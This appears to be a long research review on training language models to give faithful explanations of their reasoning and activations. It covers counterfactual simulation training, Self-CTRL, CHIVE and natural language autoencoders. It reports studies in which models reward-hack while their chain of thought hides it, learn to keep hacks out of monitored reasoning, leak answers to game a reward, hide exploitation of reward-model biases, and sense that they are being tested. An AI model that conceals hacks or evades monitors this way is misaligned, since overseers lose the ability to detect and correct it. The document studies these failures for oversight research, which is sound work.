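In one SNLI example where training improved the explanation, a man with a backpack is looking at white objects on the ground, and the question is whether it follows that he is hiking. Before training, the model said no because he might be on a street. The changed question puts him on a mountain trail, so the simulator predicted a yes, but the model still said no. After training, the model's reason was that he could just be standing there, which also applies on a trail. Hase and Potts take this as a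 sign that the location had never determined the model's answer. The model may also still have had no single reason for its answer and have learned to give one that covers more cases.

### Reporting causes or naming cues

The results on cue-based pairs could mean that the model learned to report what caused its answers, or only that it learned to name a familiar kind of cue. The second is a serious possibility because every rewritten example says that a cue had an influence. The published examples follow much the same pattern, in which the model works out its own answer, notices that the cue suggests a different one, and says it will defer.

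The low false-positive rate is evidence against the simplest version of this worry. Every original question contains a cue, so a model that had learned to attribute its answers to any cue present would make a false claim whenever the cue had not changed its answer. Instead, the trained model mostly named the cue when the cue had changed its answer. It also did so for six kinds of cue absent from its training.

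The model could still do this without any insight into how it used to decide. Training may have taught it a new procedure, in which it solves the question first and then chooses whether to defer. The reasoning would then accurately describe the new procedure, but training would have changed how the model decides as well as how it explains itself. A monitor could rely on such reasoning for cues like these, but it couldn't assume that the model would report an influence that doesn't fit the procedure, such as a bias in how the model solves the question.

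Results on cues that argue against an option give some reason to doubt that training taught the model a general ability to report influences. Hase and Potts tested comments such as one marking an answer as incorrect. These changed 18% of Qwen3-235B's answers, compared with 22% for cues that recommend an option. Training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for the recommending cues but only from 53% to 57% for the discouraging ones, though a general ability should have worked for both. The model had trained on these same discouraging cues and learned its training examples perfectly, and the rewriter's instructions covered this case. Hase and Potts point to language models' known difficulty with negation, which could explain the failure even if the model has some general ability to report influences.

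They also found no transfer between cue-based and general pairs. A model that learned to admit following a professor's opinion didn't become better at explaining answers to ordinary related questions.

In another experiment, Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original question to the changed one, so the model had to say in advance how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen. On test questions, it guessed which cue to discuss. For example, it might describe how it would treat a comment marking the correct answer when the changed question actually contained a professor's opinion. Because the six cues were equally common and nothing in the original question identified the right one, no model could guess correctly much more than about one time in six. The result still shows that a model can respond to this reward by reciting items from a list. They think a similar uncertainty may explain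 the small gains on general pairs, where the model can't tell which feature of the question will change.

A more precise test would put two cues in the same question, only one of which affects the model's answer, and remove each in turn. If the model's explanation reports the causes of its answer, it should mention only the cue whose removal changes that answer.

### Gains on one measure and losses on another

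Hase and Potts train and evaluate with the same kind of test, so a higher score may not mean greater faithfulness in general. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far such gains carry over among other faithfulness tests. Using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, they sampled several chains of thought for each question and ranked them by one measure of faithfulness. They then trained the model on the best chain, or to prefer the best over the worst, and checked its scores on the other measures.

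Four of the measures alter the chain of thought and check how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. They cut the chain short, insert a mistake, replace the text with meaningless symbols or paraphrase it. A fifth makes the model unlearn individual reasoning steps and counts how many of them the answer depends on.

Training on one of the four text-based measures improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on the other. Training on the mistake test lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the paraphrase test rewards answers that stay the same when the wording changes, while the others reward answers that change when the reasoning does. Training on the unlearning measure more reliably improved text-based scores, raising them in 24 of 30 cases on one set and 23 of 25 on the other.

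Many of the gains came from reasoning that was more consistent with the answer. In one example, a model had chosen "a spa trip" as a good way to improve health, but its reasoning was that spas mainly offer beauty treatments and stress relief. After training, the reasoning used the supplied fact that rest is good for health. The new reasoning is easier to follow, but it doesn't show how the model chose the answer.

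Sun and colleagues left out tests that use hints, because the results depend on how researchers decide whether a model has acknowledged the hint. Their findings therefore don't apply directly to CST. But they note that no gold standard for faithfulness exists, so a reward can only target a proxy. A model trained with CST may not do better on the mistake test, or on any measure its reward doesn't include.

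### Teaching a model to admit to reward hacking

The rewriting step in CST resembles an earlier method called verbalization fine-tuning. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed it to expose reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. They first train a model on reasoning that explicitly describes a cue's influence. Then they run reinforcement learning in which the model earns high reward for following new cues to wrong answers.

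The share of cases in which the model mentioned the cue's influence rose from 8% to 43% after the fine-tuning and to 94% after reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, 6% of its responses were hacks that its reasoning didn't reveal, compared with 88% without the fine-tuning and 99% with an alternative method meant to make the model less biased. These numbers imply that the models followed the cues in nearly all responses in every condition, so the fine-tuning made the hacking more visible but didn't reduce it.

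Siegel and Turpin, writing for the AI company Scale, compare a reward-hacking model to a student who writes what an opinionated professor wants to hear. They consider this behavior extremely difficult to eliminate on hard problems, so they want to train models to admit to it.

Hase and Potts compared the two methods on MMLU. CST raised the G-mean by 27 points and verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5, with CST achieving higher recall and fewer false positives. One likely reason is that verbalization fine-tuning only adds admissions where a judge model found them missing, while CST also trains the model away from reasoning that misleads the simulator, including false claims that a cue influenced its answer. However, Hase and Potts did not combine CST with reinforcement learning on a task, where hacking could also increase the model's reward.

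### Pressure on written reasoning

Many researchers object to any training that rewards or penalizes what a model writes in its reasoning, usually citing *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). If a model loses reward whenever its reasoning reveals a hack, it can recover the reward by no longer hacking or by no longer writing about it. Hiding the hack may be easier to learn because the model keeps the benefit of hacking, and developers then lose a warning sign while the hacking continues.

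In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, argues for putting "as little selection pressure on the chain-of-thought as possible". Hobbhahn's team rewards only outcomes during reinforcement learning, but he acknowledges that first training the model on written examples puts some pressure on its reasoning.

Google found the effect in one of its training runs, where a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly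 quadrupled.

This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a similar control run, where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept discussing its hacks about as often as before, so penalizing the reasoning is the likely cause. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The size of the effect may differ for other developers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum notes that quotes the passage, points out that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their chains of thought.

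Defenders of CST can reply that it rewards the model for mentioning a cue it followed, whereas Google's penalty rewarded leaving the cue out. If the model's reasoning omits a cue that changed its answer, the simulator makes a wrong prediction and the model earns less. CST also doesn't penalize the model for following the cue, so admitting that it did doesn't lower its reward.

This reply applies only to influences that the changed questions test. If a model follows both a professor's opinion and a subtler bias, and no changed question removes the bias, CST gives the model no reason to mention it. The reply is also weaker when another part of the reward penalizes the behavior the model would have to admit. A developer who discourages hacking but rewards disclosing it gives the model conflicting incentives, and the outcome depends on their relative strength.

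Reasoning can be dishonest even when training puts no pressure on it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models learned to hack while their reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem. This happened when training included a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its earlier behavior. A plausible explanation is that the models already wrote this kind of reasoning before training, so the penalty preserved it while the task reward changed their answers.

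### Tying the output to the reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tested a reward that puts two pressures on a model's reasoning. One part of the reward goes up when a monitor that reads only the prompt and the reasoning concludes that the model isn't hacking. Another part rewards reasoning that makes the model's own output predictable, whatever that output is. This part is based on the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, so it needs no labels.

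To estimate it, the model writes a group of 16 chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an output. The estimate for output ŷ and its own chain c is

log π(ŷ|x,c) − log [average of π(ŷ|x,c_k) over the group]

where π is the model's probability for the output. Suppose, for simplicity, that the group has four chains. The model gives the output a probability of 0.90 after its own chain and 0.10 after each of the others. The average is 0.30, so the reward is log 3, or 1.10. If all four chains led to the same output with a probability of 0.90, the reward would be zero, because no chain would say anything specific about its output.

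More mutual information doesn't necessarily help a monitor. Let h be the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether the output is a hack. If h depends only on the prompt and the output, then

I(ŷ;c|x) = I(h;c|x) + I(ŷ;c|h,x)

The reward increases the left side, but the monitor benefits only if the first term on the right increases. The whole increase could be in the second term, for example if the reasoning reveals how a program names its variables but not whether it cheats. Anwar and colleagues prove that reasoning with no information about the output can't help a monitor, and that reasoning with a lot of information about it may not help either.

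The experiments trained models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks that each allowed a hack. In a Python task, the model could write code for the two tests it was shown instead of solving the general problem. In a math task, any negative number counted as correct. In the third, the model had to translate mathematical statements into the proof language Lean, and earned reward for any statement that compiled, even a trivial one.

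On the math and Lean tasks, the reasoning became misleading even when the model was rewarded only for the task. The model wrote what looked like a real solution, then gave an output that exploited the flaw. Adding the monitor's reward made the reasoning more misleading on all three tasks. On the Python task, hacking declined for about 400 training steps, then returned once the model had learned to keep it out of its reasoning.

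With the mutual-information reward added, the model stopped hacking on the Python task and never started on the math task. On the Lean task, it hacked less often but didn't stop. This is probably because a model whose reasoning has to predict its output can no longer get a hack past the monitor by describing it innocently, so the easiest way to pass is to stop hacking. On the Python and math tasks, the monitor was about as accurate as when training used the true labels to reward reasoning that led the monitor to the right conclusion.

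Anwar and colleagues also had a language model rate how completely the reasoning accounted for the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Reward | Python | Math | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

In the second row, the monitor's reward made the reasoning more misleading, yet the ratings went up on the Python and math tasks. This is a reason to be careful with the ratings, because reasoning can seem complete to a reader and still hide what the model did.

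Reasoning can also earn the mutual-information reward by stating the output. Anwar and colleagues saw no such gaming in their main experiments, so they tried to provoke it by training GPT-OSS-120B on graduate-level science questions with three different prompts. With the ordinary prompt, 3.8% of the reasoning chains contained at least two copies of the answer. The share was 55.1% when they told the model in the prompt that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, and 26.0% when they described the formula and how to exploit it. A model trained only on the task copied its answer at least twice in 2.0% of chains, even with the prompt that described the formula.

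Anwar and colleagues emphasize that a judge model flagged deliberate gaming in only about 1% of the responses, and that the copying barely increased the reward. Both points are reassuring about this experiment, but a model can leak its answer without stating an intention to game the reward, and these models began leaking theirs once they had information about the evaluator's criteria.

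## Training a model's explanations and behavior to agree

Suppose the bank model's explanation gives 45% of income as the debt limit, but the model denies an application at 42%. Training can remove this mismatch by changing the stated limit or the decision. Counterfactual Simulation Training was meant to improve the model's reasoning, but some of the simulator's improvement came from changes in the model's answers. Other methods deliberately change the model's behavior or train the model to predict it.

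Changing the decision makes sense if 45% is the bank's policy and the denial was an error. But the change doesn't explain why the model denied the loan, and after training, the model no longer makes that decision.

### Fine-tuning on answers that fit the explanation

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, built training data in which the answers to related questions agree with an explanation. GPT-4 wrote related questions that the explanation should settle, and Claude 2 answered them in keeping with it. A false explanation can therefore produce false training data. For example, if the explanation is that all birds can fly, the training answer to "Can penguins fly?" is "yes".

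After training, the answers that Llama 2, a model with 13 billion parameters, gave to related questions more often matched what a simulator inferred from its explanations. The average match rate rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used in training and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven it had not been trained on. Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points on average, but it fell on the three unseen datasets where the model had been most accurate.

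Some of the improvement came from behavior changing to fit the explanation. When asked whether the film *Age of Ultron* came out after *Winter Soldier*, the model explained both before and after training that the films came out in 2015 and 2014. But its consistency on related questions rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because its answers to those questions changed. The dates are right, so the change was probably an improvement. But when Llama 2 wrote its own training data for one dataset, consistency rose by 4.4% in relative terms while accuracy fell by 5.4%.

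### Rewarding agreement from either side

Self-CTRL, the method of Pres and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning instead of invented answers. The model explains how it behaves in general, such as how it handles requests that involve discrimination, and responds to a concrete request of that kind. It produces each answer without seeing the other. A score, φ, is high if the explanation predicts the response. Depending on the task, a formula or another language model calculates φ.

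Averaged over sampled pairs, the loss is

loss = −φ · [λ log p(response) + (1−λ) log p(explanation)]

With λ = 0, a high score makes only the explanation more likely, which Pres and colleagues call explanation training. With λ = 1, it makes only the response more likely, which they call behavior training. With λ = 0.5, it makes both more likely. To train explanations, they sample several and score each against the model's most likely response. To train behavior, they score several responses against the model's most likely explanation. The same network writes both the explanation and the response, so training one can change the other. When they train only one, they add a penalty that keeps the other close to the original model's.

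Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a prompt exactly when it contains the word "bomb". If the model describes this rule, a simulator can predict every refusal, so the explanation earns the highest possible score. The policy is still bad, because the model would refuse to discuss the history of the atomic bomb but would help someone make nerve gas. Explanation training would leave the policy in place and teach the model to report it, which would help a developer find the problem. Behavior training could create such a policy, because the score doesn't depend on whether the behavior is good, and a simple rule is easier to state and follow than one that requires judgment.

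### Stating the bias of a coin

In the first task, the behavior is a simulated series of flips of a named coin, and the explanation is a short program that gives the coin's probability of heads, p. If the model's series contains h heads and t tails, the score is

φ = [h log p + t log(1−p)] / (h + t)

For 70 heads and 30 tails, a stated probability of 0.7 scores −0.611, compared with −0.693 for 0.5 and −0.765 for 0.9. The highest-scoring stated probability is always the actual share of heads. Pres and colleagues trained only the explanations here. If the reward had also trained the flips, the model could have reached the maximum score of zero by always flipping heads and stating a probability of 1.

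A Llama model with 8 billion parameters first learned to imitate 100 coins, but it was told the biases of only 50. Self-CTRL then trained the model to report the biases of 40 of the others, using only the model's own flips. Pres and colleagues measured how well the reported biases matched the flips by R², which is 1 for perfect reports and 0 for reports no better than giving every coin the average bias. On the last ten coins, which were held out of this training, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A comparison model trained on the true biases of the 40 coins reached 0.62. With only ten coins, the difference between the two methods means little, but Self-CTRL clearly made the reports more accurate without being given the true biases of the 40 coins.

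### Describing when the model refuses

The second task uses requests that test a model's safety rules. For each of ten categories, such as privacy or hate speech, the model states a rule in two or three sentences for what it will and won't write. No formula can check whether a response follows such a rule, so Pres and colleagues use a jury of eight copies of the original model, each prompted with a different moral outlook, such as utilitarianism or a rejection of it. The score is the jurors' average verdict on whether the response complies with the rule, and the jurors should disagree when the rule is vague.

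Pres and colleagues wanted the jurors to predict the response, but the predicted probabilities varied too little to train on, and it was hard to keep the jurors from judging whether the response was good. The jurors therefore check whether the response complies with a rule instead of predicting the response, which Pres and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their setup. Compliance is a weaker test because many different responses can comply with the same rule.

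In the final tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted, both with and without seeing the trained model's stated rule, whether that model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. It also wrote new requests that the trained model should refuse under its rule. The table shows the normalized gain from reading the rule, the share of the new requests that the trained model refused, and the success rate of attacks in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

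| What training updates | Normalized gain | Refused as the rule implied | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −9% | 36% | 15.0% |
| Explanations | 81% | 92% | below 15% |
| Both | 66% | 91% | 3.5% |
| Behavior | −29% | 62% | 0.5% |

Explanation training made the rules much more predictive, but partly by making them narrower. One request was for a policy that gives an AI assistant ultimate control over a software company's priorities. Before training, the model's rule for this category was that it would not make explicit statements about its inner workings or biases. It wrote the policy, and no juror found that this complied with the rule. After training, the rule prohibited instructions for hacking credit card systems, suicide methods and physical harm. The model still wrote the policy, and all eight jurors found that it complied.

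The new rule may be true, but it leaves out nearly everything a reader would want to know about how the model handles requests for control, although it does suggest that the model will comply with anything less extreme. This may explain why Gemini's predictions improved so much, to about 95% accuracy if the reported figures refer to the same test. If the model complies with most borderline requests, a predictor that always guessed "comply" could do nearly as well. The rise in correct refusals from 36% to 92% may have a similar cause. One of the narrower rules led Gemini to generate a request for instructions on engineering a deadly virus, which most safety-trained models would already refuse.

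### Does the reward favor simple behavior?

Behavior training did make the model more predictable. Without seeing any rule, Gemini predicted 78.5% of the model's responses correctly, up from 73.0%. With the rule, its accuracy was about 71% before training and 72% after, calculated from the normalized gains, so the explanations became hardly more useful. Pres and colleagues suggest that vague rules pushed the model toward generic, cautious behavior. But a comparison model trained on verdicts about its responses alone, with no stated rule, became even more predictable, with 81.5% of its responses predicted correctly. The shift may therefore come from training on a model's verdicts in general.

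The more predictable behavior was also safer, with fewer successful attacks. Accuracy on exam questions stayed within about two points of the original, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1% to 10%. The safety gain depended on the model having stated stricter rules than it followed. If its stated rules had been worse than its behavior, the same training could have made the behavior worse.

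A model can be perfectly consistent by refusing everything and describing itself that way. To prevent simple solutions like this, Pres and colleagues added a reward for engaging with requests unless the rule called for refusal, and continued ordinary instruction training alongside. In less constrained versions of the experiments, models often reported that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. The experiments don't show a model adopting anything as bad as the "bomb" rule, but the need for these safeguards suggests that agreement alone is not a safe target. Pres and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words.

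Even with the safeguards, the training data has to include cases on both sides of a rule. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly all the training requests, so a vague rule about refusals scored as well as a precise one, and the model's explanations barely improved. A bank whose records contain only approvals has the same problem, because those records fit almost any stated limit.

### Finding the causes of ordinary behavior

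Karvonen and colleagues take their training labels from the prompt-editing experiments described earlier. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), samples 30 responses to each prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 reads them and rates how unexpected the behavior is. If the behavior is surprising enough and occurs in at least 30% of responses, Claude writes a yes-or-no question to check whether a single response shows it.

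An investigator agent then edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and has another model answer that question for each one. It makes about 10 to 15 edits, including some meant to rule out competing explanations. Finally, a judge model rates how well the experiments support the agent's conclusion.

In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its chain of thought it gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list. When the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

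Each edit can become a training question about whether it would change the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer is yes if the measured change was 50 points or more and no if it was 15 or less. Karvonen and colleagues drop the cases in between. Edits that made little difference are useful negative examples because the agent had found them promising enough to test.

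The training data used only 10 responses per edit to save money, and 28,330 investigations cost about $26,000. Smaller samples make the labels less reliable. The standard error of the difference between two rates is up to 13 percentage points with 30 responses in each batch, and up to 22 with 10.

### Predicting edits and writing explanations

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the investigations in two ways. In one, the model receives its own response and a proposed edit, and learns to predict whether the edit would change the behavior. In the other, it learns to write the investigator's full report, including the causes and the experiments that support them. They trained Qwen3-8B, with Opus as the investigator, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, which investigated itself.

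Prediction training carried over to hints, which it had not targeted. The table shows how often each model predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, first when the hint had changed the answer and then when it hadn't.

| Model and type of hint | Hint mattered, before → after | Hint didn't matter, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's moral opinion | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
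| Qwen3-8B, exam hints | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's moral opinion | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hints | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

Before training, the smaller model answered "yes" almost every time, so its 100% didn't show that it could tell the cases apart. Training taught it to do so, especially for moral opinions. The larger model still tended not to answer "yes" and missed most of the influenced answers. Both models also improved on new investigations, including some based on transcripts from an automated red-teaming tool. There they roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on these models and judged from the same transcripts.

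Learning to write explanations worked less well. When asked why it gave an answer, the larger model correctly identified whether the hint had affected it in 68% of cases, up from 59%. The smaller model showed no overall improvement. It attributed its answer to the user's moral opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had affected the answer and in 82% of those where it hadn't.

On new investigations, the trained explanations helped weak simulators predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, which could already predict well from the transcript. The explanations confidently gave specific causes and were often wrong. The two kinds of training probably had different results because a yes-or-no question supplies a possible cause, whereas a model writing an explanation has to find one. Karvonen and colleagues trained the explanations by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show whether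 rewarding explanations for helping a simulator would work better.

They argue that earlier research gave too favorable a picture because it relied on hints, where the prompt contains one known cue and the behavior is chosen in advance. As evidence, they cite Hase and Potts's much smaller gains on general questions. They also concede that predicting an edit's effect is of little use in itself, since anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens.

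### Where the correct answers come from

In Self-CTRL, the correct answer depends on the model's current behavior. That behavior can be checked exactly in the coin task, but in the refusal task, copies of the same model judge whether a response fits a rule. In CHIVE, the correct answer is a measured change in the original model's behavior. Because these labels are fixed, a model can't raise its score by behaving differently, whereas it can in Self-CTRL's behavior training.

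The measurements cover only the edits the investigator thought of. Karvonen and colleagues therefore don't treat the written explanations as ground truth and expect many to be incomplete or partly wrong.

Fixed labels also become outdated if training changes the model. If the old loan model denied applicants at 42% and the new one approves them, training on the old model's labels teaches the new one to describe decisions it no longer makes. Karvonen and colleagues tested a version of prediction training with a penalty that kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behavior almost unchanged. This version's predictions were no better, but developers might still prefer it because they could add it after other training without changing how the model treats users.

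### When behavior shifts but the labels don't

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) report that outdated labels do less harm than one might expect. They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change without a cue, using labels based on its behavior before training. Its behavior still changed during training, though a penalty limited the change. When the old and new behavior required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behavior 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, its explanations matched the old behavior better.

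A match between explanations and behavior doesn't by itself show that the explanations changed, since the behavior could have shifted toward them. To test this, Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions without any explanations, while it continued to learn explanations for ordinary exam questions. In 90.5% of cases, it correctly described how removing a hint would affect its new answers. A model that hadn't learned the nonsense answers could predict them only at chance, so in this case the explanations must have followed the behavior.

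When Guo and colleagues deliberately made some labels wrong, the effect disappeared once fewer than about 70% of the labels matched the model's current behavior. Labels from a Llama model still produced the effect, even though they agreed with Qwen's own on only 53% of examples, but the accuracy of Qwen's explanations of itself fell from 88% to 69%. Systematic disagreement with another model may weaken the effect less than random errors do. All these experiments used a single known cue, the narrow setting that Karvonen and colleagues criticize.

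### Whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself

A model might predict itself well because it can use information about its own workings, or because it has learned facts about its behavior that any model could learn. To find out which, Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B that Qwen had trained on. Llama predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same with the roles reversed.

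*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite. It adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B, which shares the assistant's weights but is trained only to answer questions about the assistant accurately. In tests covering behaviors such as flattery, lying and cheating on programming tasks, the observer had a 0.907 chance of rating a randomly chosen case of bad behavior above a harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

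Sharing weights may help, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. A more capable outside model that read the transcripts without this training scored 0.828. The two trained outside models therefore scored below what is possible without inside access, and may have failed to apply what they learned to unfamiliar tests.

Part of the observer's training uses questions from the CHIVE pipeline. The observer predicts the probability that a behavior will occur after an edit and loses reward in proportion to the squared error. If the behavior occurs in 80% of samples and the observer predicts 60%, the loss is 0.2², or 0.04. This reinforcement learning raised the observer's score from 0.719 to 0.823 when it reasoned before answering. It scored higher, 0.907, when it answered immediately, mostly because of earlier training on examples.

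The training included a step to keep the assistant's behavior fixed, but its responses still shifted, and the assistant became easier to monitor. The score for questioning it directly about its behavior rose from 0.776 to 0.892, while the outside model's score rose only from 0.828 to 0.848. This suggests that most of the gain did not come from more obvious misbehavior. The assistant may have picked up some of the observer's ability to report on itself. Because the two roles affect each other, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, since the assistant could learn to evade them.

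## Explaining internal activations by reconstruction

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) applies the reconstruction reward to a model's internal state instead of a decision. As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces an *activation* for every token, a list of thousands of numbers that later layers build on. One model, the verbalizer, acts as the explainer and describes an activation in English. Another, the reconstructor, acts as the simulator and tries to rebuild the numbers from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method in May. The researcher Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar one.

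An activation may contain information that the model never writes down. If the branch manager's note influenced the loan model, the activations might show it even if the model's explanation didn't mention the note. An explanation of a decision could earn the reward by repeating a one-word verdict such as "deny", but an activation has no short verdict to repeat. One activation of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, consists of 3,584 numbers.

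### From numbers to words and back

The verbalizer and reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, which doesn't change during training. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description, and a learned linear formula converts its own last activation into a guess at the original. With each activation h scaled to length 1, and R(e) for the guess from explanation e, the two models minimize

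loss = E[‖h − R(e)‖²]

The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for smaller reconstruction errors. This reward is a version of log q(ŷ|e), with h replacing ŷ as the target. If q is a normal distribution centered on the reconstructor's guess, with a fixed spread, then log q(h|e) is a constant minus a multiple of the squared error.

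Researchers usually report the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − loss / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.60 and the reconstructor's error is 0.18, the FVE is 0.70.

### Keeping the descriptions readable

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be in English or to relate to what the activation represents. A copy of the model that hasn't been trained to take an activation in place of a word also writes nonsense when given one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor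 learns to produce the activation from the summary. The summaries are educated guesses about the activation, because Claude is given only the text.

The warm start brings FVE to about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs began producing garbled text even as FVE rose.

A Kullback–Leibler penalty like the one in Markovian training also helps keep the text readable by penalizing drift from the style the verbalizer learned in the warm start (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*).

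The verbalizer could still earn the reward by quoting the text that produced the activation. It can't copy all of the text, because the training contexts are longer than its descriptions, but it sometimes quotes whole sentences.

Another possibility is that the explanations use a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order, but little evidence against a code in which one ordinary word stands for another, because a paraphrase or translation would preserve the substitution.

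### What auditors found

Anthropic used NLAs to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The explanations led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated response, and they later found such examples.

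Other experiments tested whether the explanations describe something that affects the model's output. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and explanations of the activation at the line break already mention a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference, Δ = R(edited) − R(original), to the model's activation at that point:

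h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. This worked about half of the time, with the model rhyming on "mouse" or "house" instead.

The added vector may simply have promoted the word "mouse", which the edit contained. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting vector, the model gave odd numbers more often than with random vectors. They conclude that the explanation captures a belief that comes before the choice of number. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the added vector works like a new instruction that even numbers are penalized. The result would then show that the activation affects the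 choice, but not that it represents a belief.

NLAs may also reveal when a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any explanation referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. They flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the share of flagged responses or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would produce the same pattern even if the model had no belief about being tested.

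The auditing game is a stronger test because the answer is known. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models prefer this. An AI auditor with an NLA could find this motive without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks activations into a fixed set of features, didn't reliably help.

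This NLA was trained only on generic text, but it started from the altered model's weights, which already encoded some information about the biases. It did not help the auditor find significantly more of the individual quirks. The result also depended on the layer, as explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

### Useful descriptions with false details

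Many claims in NLA explanations are false. For one text about Korean historical records, the explanation named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about other details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens.

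The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although there was some reason to expect it to fall, since deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. When Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, the share of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support rose as reconstruction improved.

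They also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations were unsupported or contradicted. Yet a judge model that read only the explanation picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

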